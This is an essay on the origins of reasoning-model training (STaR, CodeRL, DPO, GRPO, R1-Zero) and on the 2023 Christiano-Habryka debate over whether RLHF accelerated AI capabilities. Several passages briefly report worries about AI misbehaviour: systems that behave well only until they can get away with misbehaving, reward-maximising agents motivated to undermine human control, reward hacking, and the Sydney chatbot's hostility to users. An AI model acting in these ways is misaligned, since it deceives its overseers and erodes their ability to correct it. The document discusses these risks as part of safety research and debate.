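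### Learning from correct solutions

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) came closest to the later training of reasoning models. Its method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, repeats four steps.

1. The model sees a few worked examples and writes a solution to every training problem.
2. A program compares each final answer with the stored one and keeps the solutions that match.
3. For each problem it got wrong, the model sees the right answer and tries to write a solution that leads there. The program keeps the successful ones and removes the hint.
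4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on everything the program kept, then start again with the improved model.

Zelikman and colleagues showed that steps 1, 2 and 4 approximate a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong solution has no effect, as in the rejection sampling that DeepSeek later tested.

The STaR researchers trained GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, using the fine-tuning script that came with it. Their method was inspired by expert iteration, a 2017 method for learning through self-play. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, STaR reached 72.5%, nearly matching a version of GPT-3 thirty times larger. Grade-school mathematics was much harder for it, and even with hints it found usable solutions to only 28.7% of the GSM8K training problems.

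STaR also didn't produce the long chains of thought that DeepSeek later saw. When its solutions to GSM8K problems differed in length from the human ones, they usually had fewer steps.

| Work | Reward | Model trained | Gain | RLHF code or reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranzato and colleagues | Word overlap with a reference text | Recurrent networks with 128 to 512 hidden units | 1.4 to 3.2 points of overlap | None |
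| Le and colleagues | Unit-test results | CodeT5, 770 million parameters | From 2.00% to 2.20% on APPS | None reported |
| Zelikman and colleagues | Match with the stored answer | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 10.7% on GSM8K, against 5.8% after training on answers alone | None reported |

By the end of 2022, almost every part of R1-Zero's method had been published outside human-feedback research: the policy gradient, limited updates, baselines for text, rewards from tests and training on a model's own reasoning. The clearest exception in these projects is the KL penalty against a frozen model. MIXER and CodeRL instead kept their policies close to sensible text by mixing in ordinary training on human examples, and STaR did so by restarting from the original model before each round of training.

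However, reasoning training may have drawn on RLHF even though both have roots in earlier reinforcement learning. PPO is older than its use in RLHF, but DeepSeek's papers cite InstructGPT for the version that DeepSeek turned into GRPO. The earlier work shows that a route outside human feedback was available, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek took that route.

### The turn to DPO

The route through RLHF was also indirect. In 2023 and 2024, much open work on preferences switched from reinforcement learning to DPO, which appeared in May 2023.

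DPO starts from the ideal solution of the RLHF objective, in which the policy's probabilities are proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(R/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives

$$R(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Any policy therefore implies a reward, and DPO puts this implied reward into the pairwise loss for reward models. The term $c(x)$ cancels because both responses answer the same prompt, which leaves

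$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and the policy is twice as likely as the reference model to produce the preferred response and half as likely to produce the rejected one. The difference in brackets is then about 0.14, giving a predicted 53% chance that a labeler would choose the preferred response. Training keeps widening this difference. DPO needs no rollouts, which helps explain why it used much less machine time than PPO in Tülu 3's comparison.

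In late 2024, Lambert interviewed Finbarr Timbers, a former DeepMind researcher, about the history of reinforcement learning. Lambert's timeline lists "doubt of RL" under 2023 and its "bloom" under 2024, with o1. Lambert said that a year earlier they would probably have debated PPO versus DPO, a question that no longer seemed urgent. Timbers argued that RLHF was never quite true reinforcement learning, which for him involves exploring and discovering something new.

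Interest in reinforcement learning fell among open developers before reasoning models appeared, whereas it should have grown steadily if those models were simply the next stage of RLHF. But some groups kept working on reinforcement learning. DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024, and OpenRLHF and HybridFlow came out later that year, so the software was ready when interest returned.

DPO showed that developers could train a model on human preferences without reinforcement learning. RLVR kept the reinforcement learning and dropped the preferences. Human-feedback research could therefore have contributed a great deal to reasoning models through its optimisers and software, even though its preference data contributed little.

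### Why the earlier methods stalled

CodeRL and STaR did not lead to reasoning models in 2022. In *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, Lambert lists three things that had changed by the time such training worked: stable tools and recipes, good enough base models, and clean rewards from mathematics and code. CodeRL already had unit tests and STaR had stored answers, so a lack of clean rewards can't explain the delay, which leaves immature tools and weak base models.

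If reinforcement learning software were the bottleneck, the groups with the best software should have trained reasoning models first, and good software should have worked even with older base models. If base models were the bottleneck, the same training should succeed with strong base models and fail with weak ones, however good the software.

The 2022 projects ran into practical limits. Zelikman and colleagues noted that generating text was slow, so ten attempts at each problem took about ten times as long as one. They also capped training on GSM8K to keep it from taking too long. CodeRL sampled one program per update and limited each to 512 tokens, too few for any model to learn to reason at length. R1-Zero used 16 rollouts per question, and even its initial length limit was 64 times as high as CodeRL's.

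But better tools alone didn't produce reasoning models. In their interview, Lambert described DeepMind's reinforcement-learning infrastructure as "six years ahead" and asked why this hadn't given the company a bigger lead in language models. Timbers replied that language models hadn't been a high priority there until ChatGPT's release. DeepMind's experience therefore doesn't show what those tools could have achieved with a determined effort.

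Zelikman and colleagues found direct evidence that a model needs a minimum level of ability to learn this way. GPT-2, which is smaller and older than GPT-J, couldn't get started even on simple arithmetic. They also tried sampling more varied solutions, which would normally help a model find new ones, but more of the right answers then came from wrong reasoning, and training on those solutions made the model worse.

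Reinforcement learning needs a minimum success rate. If a policy solves a problem 0.1% of the time, only 1.6% of groups of 16 rollouts contain at least one right answer, and the rest give GRPO no training signal. At a success rate of 15.6%, which was R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME at the start of training, 93% of groups contain at least one. Better software can generate more rollouts, but with a weak base model almost all of them are wasted.

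### What different base models achieved

Results from 2025 allow a rough comparison. Most of the scores below come from Zhang and colleagues' survey of R1 replications. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) cites DeepSeek's result for a 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1's solutions.

| Starting model | Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Reinforcement learning (R1-Zero) | 71.0% |
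| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning (DeepSeek) | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning (VAPO) | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Imitation of R1 | 72.6% |
| MiMo-7B | Reinforcement learning | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning (SimpleRL-Zero) | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning (Oat-Zero) | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Imitation of R1 | 55.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Imitation of R1, then reinforcement learning (Skywork-OR1) | 69.8% |

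The survey uses DeepSeek's first published score for R1-Zero, which is lower than the 77.9% in a later version of the paper.

Better recipes clearly improved results. VAPO scored 13 points more than DeepSeek's attempt with the same 32-billion-parameter base model, and Oat-Zero beat SimpleRL-Zero by nearly 7 points. This supports the view that methods and tools were still limiting performance in early 2025.

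Pretraining mattered at least as much. MiMo-7B, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, outscored DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter attempt with less than a quarter of the parameters. Xiaomi had increased the share of reasoning material in pretraining, and Lambert concludes from MiMo that the amount of mathematics and code in pretraining limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. But the two teams also trained differently, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap.

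The imitation results are more informative because the starting models are the same. Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.6% after imitating R1, but only 47.0% after DeepSeek's reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning took Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 69.8% after it had imitated R1, compared with 43.3% at best without that step. The main obstacle was therefore the difficulty of finding good reasoning by trial and error, rather than the size of these networks. In 2022, no reasoning model existed for a weaker model to imitate.

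### A controlled test of pretraining

Comparisons like these can't separate the effects of a model's pretraining from those of everything else that differs between projects. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) therefore built small models from scratch for *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. Each had 100 million parameters and learned from 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic problems, so the researchers knew exactly what its training data contained. They then trained the models with GRPO and checked every reasoning step as well as the answer.

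They measured accuracy with one attempt per problem and with 128. A model that solves a problem only 1% of the time still has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, so if reinforcement learning improves only the one-attempt score, it has probably made an existing skill more reliable. If it also improves the 128-attempt score, the model can solve problems it could not solve before.

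In the main experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. On these problems, reinforcement learning improved the one-attempt score but not the 128-attempt score. When the researchers applied reinforcement learning to problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, the models also got better at problems with 15 to 20. The largest gain in the 128-attempt score was 42 percentage points. Reinforcement learning could extend the model's abilities, but it worked best on problems just beyond those the model could already solve reliably.

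Another experiment tested whether a skill learned in one setting would carry over to another, such as from problems about zoos to problems about schools. When the second setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed there, even though half of the problems used in reinforcement learning came from that setting. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining data had included only the simplest problems from that setting.

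The researchers also tested mid-training, an extra stage of next-token training on material closer to the problems used in reinforcement learning. With the same total compute, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Using most of the compute for reinforcement learning worked best on those problems, while using most of it for mid-training worked best on the easier ones.

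These results fit the weak-base explanation well. They show why the same algorithm can fail with one model and work with another, and they are consistent with DeepSeek's early failures on 7- and 16-billion-parameter models. But a 100-million-parameter model trained only on artificial arithmetic is very different from GPT-J, so the 1% threshold may not apply to real language models.

Overall, the evidence favours weak base models as the main reason for the delay. Tools still mattered, because nobody could have discovered that a base model had become good enough without long responses and many rollouts. The most direct test would be to train GPT-J with a 2025 recipe, and a 2024 base model with CodeRL's algorithm and its 512-token limit. If the newer model improved much more than GPT-J, it would confirm that the base model was the bottleneck.

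## Would reasoning models have come as soon without RLHF?

Weak base models probably delayed reasoning models more than missing software did, which limits how much RLHF's software could have sped up their arrival. But RLHF also affected who worked on language models, how much money they had and what they thought was worth trying. AI-safety researchers argued about these wider effects in early 2023, well before o1, because they had done much of the early work on RLHF.

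### Christiano's defence

Paul Christiano led the 2017 project on Atari games and simulated robots, and the OpenAI Foundation credits him with foundational work on RLHF. In January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release, he published a defence of that work.

He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it to take actions they judge highly. He expected the basic version to run into trouble eventually, because people may not be able to tell whether a complicated action will turn out well, and a capable system might behave well only until it could get away with misbehaving. The remedies that interested him, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, also require training on expensive human judgments. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought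 such training was impractical for more mundane reasons, so they weren't interested in its deeper problems.

Christiano therefore wanted to get the basic version working first. Researchers could then observe how it failed instead of guessing, and stop spending time on problems it already solved. By turning an idea into a working system, they would also learn skills that later alignment methods would need, even methods very different from RLHF. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, often dismisses alignment plans as too complicated to work. Christiano disagreed with him because he thinks people can build complicated things in small steps, and that most of the difficulties shrink with practice.

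Christiano thought the effect on AI capabilities was small. Imitating good examples worked nearly as well as RLHF for the products of the time. RLHF would matter more as models improved, but by then more people would have a reason to develop it. Safety researchers were also a small part of the field and weren't trying to speed it up. In a footnote added later, he made a "wild guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

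### The dispute over ChatGPT

The most detailed objections came from Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum where much of the exchange took place. He saw RLHF as almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI capabilities by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. He also doubted that anyone else was about to do the same. He said the only other capabilities-focused laboratory with its own RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, where many of the staff had come from OpenAI. He put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was about two and a half years, which strengthens his point.

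Christiano replied by comparing OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which was trained to imitate outputs that reviewers rated highly, with text-davinci-003, which was trained with PPO and a reward model. The comparisons he had seen showed a real but modest difference. He thought ChatGPT became popular because anyone could talk to it easily and because few people had noticed how much language models had improved. In his view, supervised training on good dialogues would have had much the same effect, and if ChatGPT hadn't made people notice the progress, GPT-4 probably would have.

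OpenAI's earlier products give him some support. InstructGPT models became the default in the company's service for developers in January 2022, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*. Over the next ten months they drew far less attention than ChatGPT later did, so the free chat interface evidently mattered a great deal.

The claim that imitation works nearly as well is harder to defend. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) reports that models trained with human feedback wrote better summaries than models ten times their size that were trained only with supervised learning. But the supervised models had learned from summaries by ordinary Reddit users, so better examples might have closed part of the gap.

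Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which became notorious for its hostility to users. He judged it commercially unviable and treated it as an example of what a chatbot without RLHF would be like. But his account of its training relied on an outsider's guess. Others replied that Microsoft might have trained it badly, and that its access to web searches gave users another way to manipulate it.

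The two men's estimates ended up closer than their opening positions. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made his $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was happy to accept that. He guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought advanced AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly into building advanced AI and worried about the race between large companies. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, so his figures imply that RLHF was responsible for at least 4 to 8 weeks.

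Their estimates covered only ChatGPT's effects on investment and competition. Christiano had also argued that RLHF didn't seem to increase the capabilities most relevant to risk, except indirectly by making AI more useful. Reasoning models weaken that argument. If the optimisers and software from RLHF helped developers teach models to reason, RLHF contributed to a dangerous capability more directly than he allowed for.

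### Why saving time on one part may not help

A reasoning model needs adequate software, a strong enough base model and a team willing to attempt it. The earliest possible date is therefore the latest of three dates:

$$T = \max\big(T_{\text{software}},\; T_{\text{base model}},\; T_{\text{decision}}\big).$$

Suppose RLHF made the software ready in January 2024 instead of October, and good enough base models arrived in June. RLHF then saved nine months of software work but brought the first reasoning model forward by only four months, from October to June. If the base models had arrived in November, RLHF would not have brought the first reasoning model forward at all.

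The three dates also affect one another. A team with working software is more likely to try an uncertain idea, and investment pays for better base models. So we have to judge each way RLHF could have helped by which of the dates it moved.

### Code and trained staff

Most of the open reasoning projects whose software history is known started from RLHF libraries, and DeepSeek derived GRPO from the version of PPO that InstructGPT used. Without those libraries and that version of PPO, a team could have combined the original PPO paper with CodeRL's unit-test rewards and general tools for running large models.

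Christiano's account of his own work gives a rough idea of how long that might take. When he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he planned to finish a version of RLHF for language models in the first half of 2018. The team, led by Geoffrey Irving, published its first results in 2019, and Christiano later called his schedule about 2.5 times too optimistic. The team had to build much of the infrastructure for large language models while others at OpenAI were working on GPT-2.

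However, RLHF itself seems to have been delayed partly by weak base models, as reasoning models were later. In mid-2017, Alec Radford helped Christiano build a prototype with an older kind of network, the LSTM, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. A well-funded team starting in 2023 would have had far better models and tools, and could plausibly have built the software in less than a year. Much of that work could have been done while base models were still improving, so reasoning models might have been delayed by only a few months. University groups and small companies would have lost more time, because they relied on free libraries.

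John Schulman is the clearest example of someone who used experience from human-feedback training in later work. Kara Manke, writing for the University of California, Berkeley, reports that he led the reinforcement-learning team that developed ChatGPT. He then co-led OpenAI's post-training team until 2024, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI. But Schulman had learned reinforcement learning through robotics and published PPO before anyone applied it to a large language model. RLHF gave him and his colleagues practice with language models, but they got their basic training in reinforcement learning elsewhere.

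Other fields could have supplied similar people. Noam Brown came to o1 from poker, Ilge Akkaya from robotics, and the DeepSeek researchers who created R1-Zero had worked on mathematics and code. Christiano thought that even without RLHF, GPT-3's success would have drawn Schulman to language models. Losing the trained staff would therefore probably have caused a shorter delay than losing the code, although some practical knowledge, such as the need to switch off dropout, would have taken time to rediscover.

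### Money and attention after ChatGPT

The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch. Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half when he saw the figure. Without RLHF, the most plausible substitute for ChatGPT is a chatbot trained by imitation and released in the same free and simple form.

R1's development suggests that such a chatbot would have been usable but less popular. More than half of R1's gain over R1-Zero on everyday requests came before DeepSeek used any preference rewards, and the rest came in the stage that included them. Even the earlier gain overstates what imitation alone can do, because some of the examples R1 imitated came from V3, which DeepSeek had already trained on preferences. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 also overstates what a model could do without human feedback, because people's ratings decided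 which outputs it imitated.

*Teaching AI to reason*, an introduction written after o1, overstates RLHF's importance when it says that GPT "only became useful" once developers added it. Christiano pointed out that language-model applications were already making hundreds of millions of dollars. Lambert's slides for the RLHF Book talk *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* describe the gain more modestly as direct answers, better style and a product people could use every day.

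More money would have hastened reasoning models mainly by paying for better base models and more computing power. But OpenAI released GPT-4 less than four months after ChatGPT, too soon for ChatGPT's success to have paid for GPT-4's pretraining. Kaiser named GPT-4 as an example of the kind of model that reasoning training starts from. OpenAI may therefore have had a good enough base model without the investment that ChatGPT attracted, though that investment could still have paid for the experiments that led to o1.

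ChatGPT probably mattered more to OpenAI's competitors than to OpenAI. According to Timbers, DeepMind made language models a high priority only after ChatGPT's release. Without it, DeepMind and others might have started later, although a chatbot trained by imitation could have had a similar effect.

Christiano still expected a substitute in October 2023, when he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that if ChatGPT hadn't drawn wide attention, there was a reasonable chance that GPT-4 would have, and failing that GPT-4.5. He nevertheless thought the faster progress that followed ChatGPT was probably harmful on balance, though less harmful than speeding up AI in general, because governments had also begun to prepare sooner.

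He added that slowing AI by a year would delay it by less than a year overall, because developers would later make up half, or even two thirds, of the lost time. If a head start shrinks in the same way, a year gained through ChatGPT's publicity would end up as four to six months.

### Confidence that reinforcement learning would work

RLHF showed that reinforcement learning could turn a large pretrained model into a better product. This could have made managers more willing to pay for reasoning experiments, but the evidence is circumstantial. OpenAI published its summarisation results in 2020 and InstructGPT in 2022, yet developers of open models still lost interest in reinforcement learning in 2023. RLHF had mostly taught models to give answers that people liked, which is poor evidence that a model could discover long chains of reasoning by trial and error.

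The o1 researchers gave other reasons for trying the method, such as Brown's experience with games and the slow progress of ordinary training on GSM8K. Those reasons would have existed without RLHF. But games alone couldn't show that the method would be stable on a language model with billions of weights, and few companies would have spent millions of dollars because of CodeRL's tiny gain.

RLHF may have helped most by making the first attempt easier to start. OpenAI had been running PPO on language models for years, so its researchers probably didn't need anyone to approve a new system before trying a different reward. Without RLHF, a sceptical manager could have delayed the first attempt even after suitable base models existed. After OpenAI published o1's results, other laboratories had much better evidence that reasoning training worked, so they no longer needed RLHF as a reason to try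 it.

### Would someone have built it anyway?

Christiano told the podcast that RLHF was a natural step that he expected people to take at some point, so his own work was "mostly a case of acceleration." This conflicts with his argument that imitation was nearly as good, because other companies would then have had little reason to build RLHF, and if they did have a strong reason, it mattered commercially. He reconciled the two arguments by saying that RLHF had little commercial value when he worked on it, and that others would have developed it once it had more. That is coherent, but it implies that without the early work, RLHF might have arrived years later than it did.

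Independent attempts at RLHF give his view little support. Habryka could find no capabilities lab that had built a pipeline without people from OpenAI, and Irving had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, so a pipeline there might not have been independent either. Christiano thought that Schulman's team would have built RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety and would have stayed away from the work if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF was removing a commercial bottleneck. Schulman's later career fits both descriptions, since he spent two years improving OpenAI's products and then worked on alignment at Anthropic.

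The case for a substitute is stronger for reasoning models. Researchers had already trained text generators on automatic scores without an RLHF reward model. GRPO and a very similar method appeared in the same month, which suggests that many people were working on similar problems. R1 is weaker evidence, because DeepSeek finished it after o1 had shown that such a model was possible.

Feasible ideas can go unused for years. TeamDay's *John Schulman* quotes Schulman as believing that, with full hindsight, a few people could have built a model at the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. OpenAI reached that level in 2022. Far fewer companies were looking for ways to improve language models in 2018. By 2024, several of the world's richest companies were competing to improve them, so a promising method was less likely to be overlooked for three or four years.

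RLHF therefore probably brought reasoning models forward by several months, perhaps by as much as a year, but they would probably have been possible without it. R1-Zero learned to reason without a preference reward, and other fields had a usable optimiser and suitable rewards. The delay without RLHF would have been longer only if no chatbot trained by imitation had become popular, no team from games or mathematics had been willing to try building reasoning models, and no company had been ready to write the software.

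### What replaceability does to credit and blame

Another critic in the 2023 discussion argued that the safety researchers' work on RLHF either had no net effect, because others would have developed it anyway, or made them to blame for the capabilities it produced, because others wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner or differently still matters, and that most progress in science and engineering has only this kind of effect. Bringing a worldwide technology forward by even a week is a large effect for a small group to have.

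The same discount applies to RLHF's benefits. If safety researchers introduced it a year before someone else would have, they can claim credit for a year of better-behaved models and earlier alignment research, but not for all the good that RLHF has done since. Habryka complained that some people had defended their RLHF research as work that nobody else would do while also arguing that it barely sped up AI. Critics make the opposite mistake if they blame RLHF for the whole ChatGPT boom but assume that its safety benefits would have come anyway.

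The discounts need not be equal, though. Researchers could study RLHF for years before it was commercially important, so an early start could have helped alignment research more than it helped products. Christiano conceded that this advantage was smaller than he had hoped. He had expected follow-up methods such as debate to give interesting results with a fairly small version of GPT-3, but he underestimated the model size needed by about two orders of magnitude. Most of that follow-up work seemed to need later models, so researchers could have waited. The early start may still have affected which method developers adopted. Christiano preferred RLHF to cruder fixes partly because developers can change what it rewards.

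Reasoning models shift the balance further towards RLHF's downsides. Their developers could reuse its optimisers and software without the human judgments that were Christiano's reason for working on it. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (September 2026) wrote that developers now train agents by reinforcement learning "to get as much reward as they can", and warned that this could motivate the agents to undermine human control. He doesn't revisit his 2023 estimate of RLHF's effect in the statement. Research on human feedback may still help with the risk he describes, because it gave people early experience of reward hacking.

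Christiano's view of how little time is left also makes a delay more valuable than it seemed in 2023. He said then that later time would be worth more, because governments and researchers would know more and be readier to act. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down. If RLHF made reasoning models arrive several months sooner, some of the time lost may have been this more valuable time.
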